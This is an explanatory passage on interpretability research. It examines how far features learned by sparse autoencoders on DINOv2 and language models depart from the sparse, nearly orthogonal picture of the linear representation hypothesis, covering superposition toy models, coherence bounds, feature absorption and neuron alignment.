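# How far learned neural features depart from being sparse and nearly orthogonal

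## The assumption that features are sparse and nearly orthogonal

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. A network is a stack of layers that processes its input in pieces called tokens. These are words and parts of words in a language model, and small square image patches in a vision transformer. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Each position in the list is a neuron, so an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. For example, the base version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, turns each patch into a point in 768 dimensions.

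A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some neurons respond to a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated ones, especially in language models. Most work in the field now assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In its full form, the hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in activation space, there are far more directions than neurons, the directions lie nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few features are active on any one input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

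*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from this hypothesis in studying DINOv2 and found that the model fits it only in part. Many of the extracted directions overlap more than the hypothesis allows, and some of the structure is dense rather than sparse. How strongly these findings count against the hypothesis depends on exactly what it requires.

### Three features in two dimensions

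*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents three features, red, green and blue, in a layer with two neurons. Each colour has an arrow of length 1, at 120° to the other two. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The activation is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. The readout for a colour is the inner product of the activation with that colour's arrow, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

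| Colours present | Activation | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is present, green and blue each read −1/2. This is interference, the contribution one active feature makes to the reading of another because their directions overlap. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference here and leaves exactly (1, 0, 0). With two colours present, each reads at half its true strength, though the activation still determines the colours uniquely. With all three, white lands on the same point as black, and no method of reading can tell them apart. Weaker mixtures can also share a point. A dark red of strength 1/3 and a salmon made of full red with 2/3 each of green and blue both give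 (1/3, 0).

Superposition means storing more features than neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. It works in this example as long as few colours appear at once.

### The 2022 toy models

The idea is older, but an experiment at the AI company Anthropic made it standard. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each input x was a list of feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into a narrow layer, h = Wx, and was trained to rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset. The columns of W are the feature directions, used both to write features into h and to read them back out. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

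In one set of runs, Elhage and colleagues used networks with 20 features and 5 neurons. When every feature was always active, the ReLU network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did so at every level of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first as antipodal pairs (two features in exactly opposite directions) and later in other shapes. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored two in orthogonal directions and omitted the other three when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

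The smallest case, with one neuron and two features, shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the neuron. It can record one feature exactly and ignore the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can record one feature as +1 and the other as −1, with a ReLU to separate positive from negative. The shared neuron fails only when both features are present and cancel, so its expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p². At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. The two errors are equal at p = 1/2.

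Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They were also unsure how to define a feature. They considered any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last of these without committing to it. The question does not arise in the toy models, where the experimenters choose the features, but it does in DINOv2, where nobody has a list of them.

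### The definition in Fel et al.

Fel and colleagues state the hypothesis in a form that one can check against measurements. An activation a, with d dimensions, satisfies it if a = zD. Here D is a dictionary, a collection of c directions of length 1 called atoms, and z is the code, the list of coefficients that gives the amount of each atom in the sum. There are three conditions:

- (i) Overcompleteness: c is much larger than d.
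- (ii) Quasi-orthogonality: μ(D) = max |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over all pairs of different atoms.
- (iii) Sparsity: at most k coefficients in z are non-zero, and k is much smaller than c.

The mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, which equals their largest absolute inner product when all atoms have length 1. It is 0 when all atoms are at right angles and 1 when two of them lie on the same line. It cannot reach 0 when there are more atoms than dimensions, and the Welch bound gives a lower bound on it. The DINOv2 dictionary had 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, with eight active per token. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few atoms.

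The definition fixes neither ε nor k, so whether a dictionary meets it depends on the bounds chosen. Condition (ii) is strict because mutual coherence is a maximum. A dictionary of 32,000 atoms has about 512 million pairs, and one close pair is enough to push μ towards 1. An antipodal pair does the same, because the absolute value gives opposite directions the same coherence as identical ones. Yet the toy networks tend to learn antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, because a ReLU removes negative interference without adding to the loss when one feature is active. The standard demonstration of superposition therefore produced arrangements that fail the standard definition, since μ is 1 for an antipodal pair and 1/2 for the triangle of colours. The expectation of near-orthogonality applies to wide layers and rests on a separate argument.

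### Why wide layers should have room

A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at exact right angles. If one tolerates small overlaps, the number grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this, a 1984 result on squeezing points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. A short proof appears in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Build c directions whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The inner product of any two is then an average of d coin flips, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Summed over all pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most c²·exp(−dμ²/2). To keep this below δ it is enough to have

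d = (2/μ²)(2 ln c − ln δ).

Since c enters only through its logarithm, a modest increase in width pays for a huge increase in directions.

The tolerance matters a great deal, though. With δ = 1/2, a tolerance of 0.1 and 768 dimensions, the width of DINOv2, the formula covers only four random directions, which is useless when 768 exactly orthogonal ones are available. At ten times the width and the same tolerance, it covers about 150 million. For 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, it guarantees a mutual coherence of at most about 0.24. Choosing the directions more carefully can lower the coherence, but "nearly orthogonal" at this width is still looser than the word "exponentially" suggests.

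The same mathematics means that we can conclude little from finding that features are nearly orthogonal. Lee and colleagues recall a well-known result that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions in a language model. Other researchers then observed that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions, which made the result somewhat less convincing.

Sparsity does the rest of the work. Reading feature i with its own atom gives

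Dᵢ · a = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(Dᵢ · Dⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other atoms. Inactive features have zⱼ = 0 and drop out, so 31,992 of the 32,000 contribute nothing. If coefficients never exceed 1 in size, the error is at most kμ. With eight active features and a coherence of 0.24 that comes to 1.9, almost twice the largest possible signal, which sounds fatal. But it would take eight overlaps that are all as large as possible and all push the same way. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, with mixed signs. The contributions then add up like a random walk, as the forum post *some costs of superposition* observes, so the total grows with the square root of k. For eight features it is about 0.1.

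### How many features a linear readout can recover

How many features a layer can hold depends largely on whether the readout must work for the worst input or only for a typical one. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover all c features, to within a set error, whichever k of them are active. A width of order k² log c suffices, and they prove that almost as much is necessary, of order (k²/log k)·log(c/k). If the readout can be non-linear and solve for the sparsest explanation of each activation, a width of order k log(c/k) is enough, by classical results in compressed sensing. Adding an offset and an activation function to the linear readout does not help much. So an activation can be a sum of feature directions even when no linear probe (a linear map trained to read an answer from the activations) can recover those features. Under both bounds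 a layer can hold exponentially many features, but a linear readout puts a tighter limit on how many can be active together.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the readout has to work only for a given set of active features, rather than for every possible set, then randomly drawn directions are enough with high probability at a width of order k log c. With eight active features out of 32,000, a permitted error of 0.5, no noise and a one-in-ten chance of failure, the construction that Garg and colleagues use for every set needs about 11,800 dimensions. Vompa's bound for a given set is about 860, compared with the 768 dimensions of DINOv2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar split for features that are either on or off. Their readout tolerates on the order of d/log c active features on random inputs and at best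 about √d in the worst case.

Vompa's bound is the more realistic of the two, but it assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features are active together. If features that occur together also point in similar directions, their contributions no longer cancel, which can help or hurt. Much of the case for the hypothesis depends on whether real dictionaries have that pattern, which is an empirical question.

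### Linear does not imply orthogonal

Several claims share the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between the weak claim that some features are directions and the strong claim that all of them are. The strong claim already has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that is not a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to be about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Fel and colleagues' definition is strong in another sense, because it also requires the directions to be many, sparsely used and nearly orthogonal. A network could break those requirements and still represent every feature as a direction.

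It could even keep them all linearly readable. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's representation vector, the direction that writes it into the activation, from its probe vector, the direction that reads it out. If two features have representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between them is 0.8, yet the probe vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) each give 1 for their own feature and 0 for the other. Reading features without much interference requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another.

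Features also need not be nearly orthogonal in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal directions, then add one long shared component to every representation vector and a different long shared component to every probe vector. All the representation vectors now point almost the same way, but a width of order k² log c still suffices. This construction needs long vectors, and long probe vectors amplify noise (by a factor of 5/3 in the example with two features in two dimensions, where both probe vectors have that length). If all representation and probe vectors must have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, the directions of different features must be close to orthogonal.

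A dictionary with high coherence therefore contradicts condition (ii) without showing that features are non-linear, or that linear probes must fail.

### Four separate questions

Discussions of this hypothesis tend to run together four questions about a dictionary:

1. Is the code sparse, with few atoms active on each input?
2. Are the atoms nearly orthogonal, pair by pair?
3. Do the atoms spread evenly over the available directions, or crowd into some of them?
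4. Do the atoms line up with single neurons?

The hypothesis states only that the code is sparse and the atoms are nearly orthogonal. It does not state that the atoms are evenly spread, which is a different property from having small overlaps. The three colour arrows are spread as evenly as possible over the plane, yet their cosines are −1/2. Conversely, 32,000 random atoms confined to half of DINOv2's 768 dimensions would be spread very unevenly, but their typical overlaps would be only about 1.4 times as large as if they used all 768.

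The definition has even less to do with whether features align with neurons. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the two feature directions remain orthogonal and the activation carries the same information.

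## How the dictionary is learned, and what the method builds in

To answer these questions about DINOv2, researchers need a dictionary, which they get by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. The training method also affects the atoms and codes, so their measurements reflect both DINOv2 and the method.

### From activations to codes and atoms

An SAE works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation a into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation â:

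z = σ((a − b)E + e)

â = zD + b

Here D is the dictionary, E is a matrix of encoder weights, b and e are adjustable offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most coefficients to zero. Each latent therefore has two directions. Its column of E determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and its row of D, the atom, is what it adds to the reconstruction. Each training step takes a batch of activations, measures the squared distance between a and â, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers work out what a latent means only after training, from the inputs that activate it.

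SAEs differ mainly in the rule σ. Early versions used a ReLU and penalised the sum of the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes these versions along with BatchTopK, which keeps the b × k largest coefficients across a batch of b tokens. k is then the average number kept per token, so with k = 8, a cluttered patch might get 15 atoms and a patch of blank sky might get two. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

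### The DINOv2 set-up

Fel and colleagues used the base version of DINOv2 with four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no particular part of the image. Each image gives 261 activations, one for each of 256 patches, the four registers and a summary token called cls. Each activation is a list of 768 numbers. They trained the dictionary on 1.4 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, randomly altered to add variety. One pass through these images yields about 365 million activations.

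The SAE has 32,000 latents, about 42 for every neuron. BatchTopK keeps an average of eight active per token, or one in 4,000, and no coefficient can be negative. After 50 passes through the data, the reconstruction accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations, leaving less than 12% that the dictionary doesn't describe.

Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE lets an atom point in any direction. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first ran k-means, which groups similar points and represents each group by its mean, or centroid. This produced 128,000 centroids, each representing about 2,900 tokens, counting a single pass. The dictionary is then D = SC, where C holds the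 centroids and each row of S holds the weights for one atom.

### The sparsity level is a choice

Fel and colleagues chose eight active atoms per token before training the dictionary, so the sparsity of the codes is not evidence that DINOv2 itself uses few features at a time.

Good reconstruction adds only a little evidence for the hypothesis. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on DINOv2 that used SAEs with 2,000 atoms and 90% sparsity, or about 200 active atoms per token. The best of these SAEs explained between 89% and 90% of the variance. The later experiment explained a similar share with eight active atoms, although the two prepared their data differently. If no dictionary could rebuild the activations from a few atoms, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Success is much less informative, because activations that fall into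 tight clusters could also be rebuilt from a few atoms, or even from one, as in k-means.

Departures from sparsity are more informative, because they appear even though the method limits each token to eight active atoms. A latent that is active on nearly every token takes up one of those eight places each time. In language models, such dense latents have also passed a retraining test meant to distinguish artefacts from real structure.

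The chosen sparsity level can also distort the atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from known, exactly orthogonal features, so any overlap in the learned dictionary had to come from the SAE. Their smallest example had five features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with two active latents on average recovered all five features. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, the atoms gained a negative component instead.

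The SAE mixes features because doing so reduces the reconstruction error. In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active latents. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same limit. Training therefore favours the wrong atoms, and anyone following the usual practice of choosing the SAE with the better reconstruction at a given sparsity would reject the right ones. The SAE also mixed features when it was allowed too many active latents (18 instead of 11), but many latents were still correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

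They also trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. Nobody knows the right number for a DINOv2 token. If it is well above eight, and if image features are correlated, as one would expect, some overlap between atoms would appear even if the underlying features were orthogonal.

### Different seeds give different atoms

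Training starts from random weights set by a seed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs four times on the same data, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired up the atoms to maximize the average cosine between partners, and they call this average the stability. It is 1 if every atom reappears exactly, but was only 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2.

They interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the atoms recur and the other half are new. But the average would be the same if every atom came back half changed, so it does not establish this on its own. Some atoms do recur almost exactly, and the best match had a cosine of 0.99. In one comparison, though, the second most important atom for recognising rabbits had a cosine of at most 0.58 with any atom in the other run. A claim about one atom in an unconstrained SAE may therefore hold only for one training seed.

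The archetypal SAE constrains its atoms to the convex hull of 32,000 centroids to make the dictionary more stable. The recommended version, the relaxed archetypal SAE, lets each atom move a small distance outside the hull. It had a stability of 0.93 and almost the same reconstruction quality as the TopK SAE.

The evidence for this improvement is experimental. The paper proves a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be, but for two runs on identical data the bound is so loose that any two dictionaries inside the hull satisfy it. The published pseudocode starts each atom at a particular centroid instead of a random point. If runs with different seeds share their centroids, they start from the same dictionary, which may account for part of their agreement.

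### What the hull constraint does to the geometry

A weighted average of activations is likely to resemble the activations. Averaging could therefore make the DINOv2 atoms distributed and mutually aligned, whatever the underlying features look like. Neither paper tests this directly, but simple algebra shows how it could happen.

Suppose each activation is a shared mean m plus an independent deviation whose average squared length is s². An atom that averages n activations equally has a squared length of about |m|² + s²/n. Two atoms made from different activations have an inner product of about |m|², since their deviations are unrelated. The cosine between them is therefore about

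|m|² / (|m|² + s²/n).

If |m|² is a tenth of s², two single activations have a cosine of about 0.09, two averages of ten activations have a cosine of about 0.5, and two averages of a hundred have a cosine of about 0.91. Averaging shrinks the differences between activations and keeps what they share. Training starts from centroids, which are already averages, though the activations it averages are not chosen at random.

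The covariance of the activations has a similar effect. If activations vary mainly along a few directions, so do mixtures of them. Atoms spread evenly over 50 dimensions would typically overlap by 0.14, compared with 0.036 over all 768. Activations also usually have weight on most neurons, so their averages usually do too. An atom would align with a single neuron only if the mixture cancelled nearly all the weight on the others.

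*Archetypal SAE* includes the comparison one would want, though on dictionaries of only 2,000 atoms:

| SAE on DINOv2 | Variance explained | Stability | Mutual coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.728 | 141.6 | 372 |
| JumpReLU (a threshold in place of a fixed number) | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.560 | 128.0 | 371 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.973 | 5.89 | 310 |

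The two ranks measure how evenly the atoms use the available dimensions. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction. That direction holds 0.7% of the total in the TopK dictionary and 17% in the archetypal one. Effective rank takes all directions into account and fell much less than stable rank, so the archetypal atoms have a strong shared component but still differ in many other ways.

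The three SAEs explain almost the same variance with very different geometries, so we cannot use reconstruction to determine which geometry belongs to DINOv2. The mean is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers first standardised each neuron's values, which sets the mean to zero. The covariance is a more likely source. The constraint does not strictly rule out other directions here, because when the mean is zero, the hull contains the origin and a short enough vector in any direction the data span. But an arbitrary direction requires a finely balanced mixture of centroids, and training starts from single centroids.

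Several results suggest that distortion by the method is not the whole explanation. The unconstrained SAEs also had high coherence, at 0.56 and 0.73, compared with a guarantee of about 0.20 for 2,000 random directions under the formula for random dictionaries given earlier. Semi-NMF, an older method that does not confine atoms to the hull, produced a stable rank of 5.38, although it explained only 67% of the variance. Coherence also reflects only the closest pair of atoms, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues describe the atoms of another archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 as not collinear.

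The archetypal atoms also did better on tests where the right answer was at least partly known. For an image classifier (ViT) and dictionaries of 32,000 atoms, the researchers compared the direction the classifier uses for each class with the closest atom. The average cosine was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with its loosest setting and 0.29 for TopK. In another test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether some latent could detect each object from DINOv2's activations. The accuracy was 94% for the archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. With 20 possible objects, a latent that never fires would be right 80% of the time, so TopK barely beat that baseline. These results suggest that the more aligned dictionary may also be more accurate.

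For the 32,000-atom dictionary, Fel and colleagues compare the atoms with random directions and with a Grassmannian frame, a set of directions arranged to overlap as little as possible. Neither baseline matches the mean or covariance of DINOv2's activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that uneven covariance could explain why the atoms concentrate in some directions, because an SAE reduces its error most by placing atoms where the activations vary most. This effect would occur even without the hull constraint. A baseline of random mixtures of centroids would show how much of the overlap comes from the activations alone.

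### Absorption

Overlap can also arise when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and its initial letter would have to activate both. It can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short" and leaving the initial-letter latent off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

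They first produced absorption with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became a combination of both features. The reconstruction was still perfect. If the two parts of that atom are equal, its cosine with the atom for feature 0 is 0.71, although the features are orthogonal. If another feature also implied feature 0 and absorbed it in the same way, the atoms for the two absorbing features would have a cosine of 0.5. Many such features could form a cluster of atoms.

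In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects words starting with S with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but a second latent does. The second latent's atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction. Removing that direction from the second latent's atom removed most of the latent's effect on the model's spelling answer.

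Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The tests did not cover DINOv2, but visual features also form hierarchies. A rabbit's ear, for example, implies an animal.

### The geometry of the dictionary and the geometry of the features

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such effects from the training objective. It considers an idealised dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the non-negative coefficients. At any optimum, the angles between atoms are constrained by how their latents fire together.

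The condition is fairly simple for two latents. Let c be the cosine between their atoms, z₂ the coefficient of latent 2, which is sometimes off, and m₂ the average of z₂. Then −c must lie between the smallest and largest values of z₂/m₂ − 1 over all inputs on which latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

If the latents are sparse and independent, latent 2 is sometimes off and sometimes far above its average while latent 1 is off. The numbers then run from −1 to above 1, so the objective allows every cosine, and the learned angles can reflect the network's own. If latent 2 instead never falls below 40% of its average while latent 1 is off, the numbers start at −0.6, and the cosine c between the two atoms cannot exceed 0.6 in an optimal dictionary.

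If latent 2 is active only when latent 1 is, the only value is −1, which requires c = 1. The two atoms would then have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain distinct atoms for a general feature and a specific one that implies it, if both latents fire whenever their features are present. It has to split or absorb the general feature, even if the network represents the two features as separate directions.

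Dorrell also shows that as a dictionary grows very wide, its categories become finer until each direction in the data has its own atom. The angles between atoms are then the angles between activations. His theory does not cover BatchTopK or the hull constraint, so it applies to the DINOv2 dictionary only by analogy. He reports that real SAEs satisfy his conditions on the data they were trained on, but increasingly fail them on data less like the training data.

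Even exact reconstruction does not guarantee that atoms correspond one to one with features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026) prove that the similarity of two atoms and the similarity of their firing patterns can vary independently. One of their models splits a single feature into several latents with the same atom, each active on a different part of the inputs. This split leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the mutual coherence to 1. Conversely, two orthogonal atoms that always fire together in fixed proportion can represent a single feature whose direction lies between them.

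## Atoms spread over many neurons

An atom in the DINOv2 dictionary is a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. The atom is neuron-aligned if nearly all of its weight is on one neuron, and distributed if many neurons share the weight. How often the atom is active is a separate matter, which depends on the code. Papers use "sparse" and "dense" for both properties, so they are easy to confuse, but all four combinations occur:

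| | Active on few inputs | Active on most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned | A neuron in Llama 3.1 tied to naming state capitals | Twelve neurons in Llama 3.1 that are active whatever the task |
| Distributed | A latent for Arabic script in a one-layer language model | Latents for a patch's position in DINOv2 |

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found the Arabic latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* by training an SAE on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Even so, the latent's atom has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons. The Llama neurons come from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A single neuron can count as an atom here because the neuron axes form a dictionary with one atom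 per neuron.

### The Hoyer score

Fel and colleagues measure how widely an atom is spread with the Hoyer score. For an atom x with d entries, it is

H(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖x‖₂ is the length of x. If n neurons share the weight equally and the others have none, the ratio ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is √n. The formula rescales this ratio so that one neuron gives 1 and all d neurons give 0. In DINOv2, √d is about 27.7:

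| Atom in 768 dimensions | ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight on 10 neurons | 3.16 | 0.92 |
| Equal weight on 100 neurons | 10 | 0.66 |
| Random Gaussian vector | about 22.1 | about 0.21 |
| Equal weight on all 768 neurons | 27.7 | 0 |

A random Gaussian vector, whose entries are drawn independently from a bell curve, scores above 0 because some entries happen to be larger than others. Its score matches that of an atom with equal weight on about 489 neurons. As d grows, the vector's score approaches 1 − √(2/π), or about 0.202, the baseline Fel and colleagues quote.

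Their DINOv2 atoms score slightly above this baseline and far below 1. None comes close to aligning with a single neuron, and the typical atom involves hundreds.

However, the score depends heavily on the many small entries, so it can be low even when one neuron stands out. If one neuron holds 10% of an atom's squared length, about 77 times an equal share, and the rest is random, the score is only 0.24. If the neuron holds 35%, the score is 0.35. Scores just above the random level therefore don't rule out atoms in which one neuron has a much larger weight than the others.

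The small excess over the baseline could also come from differences in scale between neurons rather than from features. The baseline gives every neuron the same scale, but real neurons vary by different amounts. If half of them varied twice as much as the other half, random directions stretched to match would score about 0.25. The convex-hull constraint may also affect the scores by spreading atoms over more neurons. A fairer baseline would use random directions scaled to match DINOv2's activations on each neuron.

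### When the axes mean something

Rotating the activation space changes an atom's Hoyer score without changing its angle to any other atom. When Shi and colleagues' two neuron-aligned features are rotated by 45°, both scores fall from 1 to 0. In 768 dimensions, a random rotation would give almost any atom a score of about 0.21, even one that started on a single neuron. The score therefore measures how atoms align with a particular set of axes, and it is informative only if those axes have a special role in the network.

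Only some layers tie features to individual neurons. A transformer carries each token's information in a running total called the residual stream, which each part of the network reads from and adds to. These operations are mostly matrix multiplications, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have a network that computes the same function, which means nothing ties a feature to a particular axis of the stream.

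By contrast, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each transformer block expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and projects the result back into the stream. Rotating the neurons' values before the non-linear function changes the result, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45° gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Aligning features with neurons in such a basis can help a network, because each neuron can then apply its own threshold to a single feature.

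The DINOv2 atoms describe token embeddings, which belong to the residual stream. To a first approximation, the stream has no special axes, so one would expect scores near 0.21 whatever the features were. The low scores that Fel and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about how DINOv2 organises its features, though a high score would have been surprising. The approximation is not exact, because layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size, also rescales each coordinate separately. Fel and colleagues speculate that this stretches DINOv2's activation space in some directions.

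### Comparing latents with neurons in language models

Language models offer a better test, because researchers have compared latents with the neurons inside MLPs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream receives the outputs of all earlier MLPs, so a latent might just be picking up one of their neurons. If so, there would be little reason to train an SAE, since researchers could look at the neurons directly.

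To check this, they took a random subset of the latents in an SAE with about a million, and correlated each latent's activity with that of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. At 0.3, a neuron accounts for 9% of the variance in the latent's activity. They also compared what activated a latent with what activated its best-matching neuron, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

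A low correlation does not prove that a latent draws on many neurons. If a neuron responded equally often to 12 rare, unrelated things and a latent responded to just one of them, their correlation would be about 1/√12, or 0.29, even if no other neuron were involved. This kind of mixing is common. The neuron that best matches the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The neuron that best matches a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, has a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

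The weights in the atoms give more direct evidence. The three largest coefficients in the Arabic atom are all negative, so no single neuron that switches on for Arabic could replace it. But the atom does differ from a random direction. It has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value, while a random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12.

To check whether such a direction was an accident of training the SAE, Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random seed, with its own SAE, and looked for matching latents. The best match for the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91, and the best match for a Hebrew latent had a correlation of 0.92. The best-matching neuron in the Hebrew latent's own model had a correlation of only 0.1. These latents may not be typical, because the researchers chose them for being easy to check.

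The forum post *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* covers a whole dictionary instead of a few examples. Its author trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the MLP neurons of another one-layer model, which had 2,048 of them. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the author set these aside. For the rest, the author calculated how much of each atom's squared length fell on its largest neuron and on the next nine:

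| Type of atom | Criterion | Share of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one neuron | Over 35% on the largest, under 10% on the next nine | 3.9% |
| Mostly about ten neurons | Everything else | 4.0% |
| Distributed | Under 35% on the ten largest together | 92.1% |

Few atoms involved only a few neurons. One that did was a latent for headlines in title case, which a single neuron dominated. The author had expected many such atoms, because only a few neurons are active on any one input.

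The category of distributed atoms is broad. An atom with 30% of its squared length on its top ten of 2,048 neurons would count as distributed, although a random direction would have only about 5% on its top ten. Excess kurtosis, a second measure of concentration, is 0 when an atom's weights follow a bell curve and rises when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Nearly all the atoms had a higher kurtosis than random directions, as one would expect in a privileged basis, which suggests that such concentration is common. Most atoms in this model are therefore spread over many neurons, but they put far more weight on some neurons than a random direction would.

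The atoms may also look more spread out than the features they represent. The author could not rule out that the SAE adds noise to each atom, and a bug in the training code let the atoms' lengths drift. The MLP's output also has only 512 dimensions, so at least 1,536 of the 2,048 dimensions have no effect on anything later in the model. A considerable part of each atom lies in these dimensions and adds to the count of neurons.

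### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest evidence in favour of neurons comes from Arora and colleagues. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for how a model does one task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence templates, including harder ones such as "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

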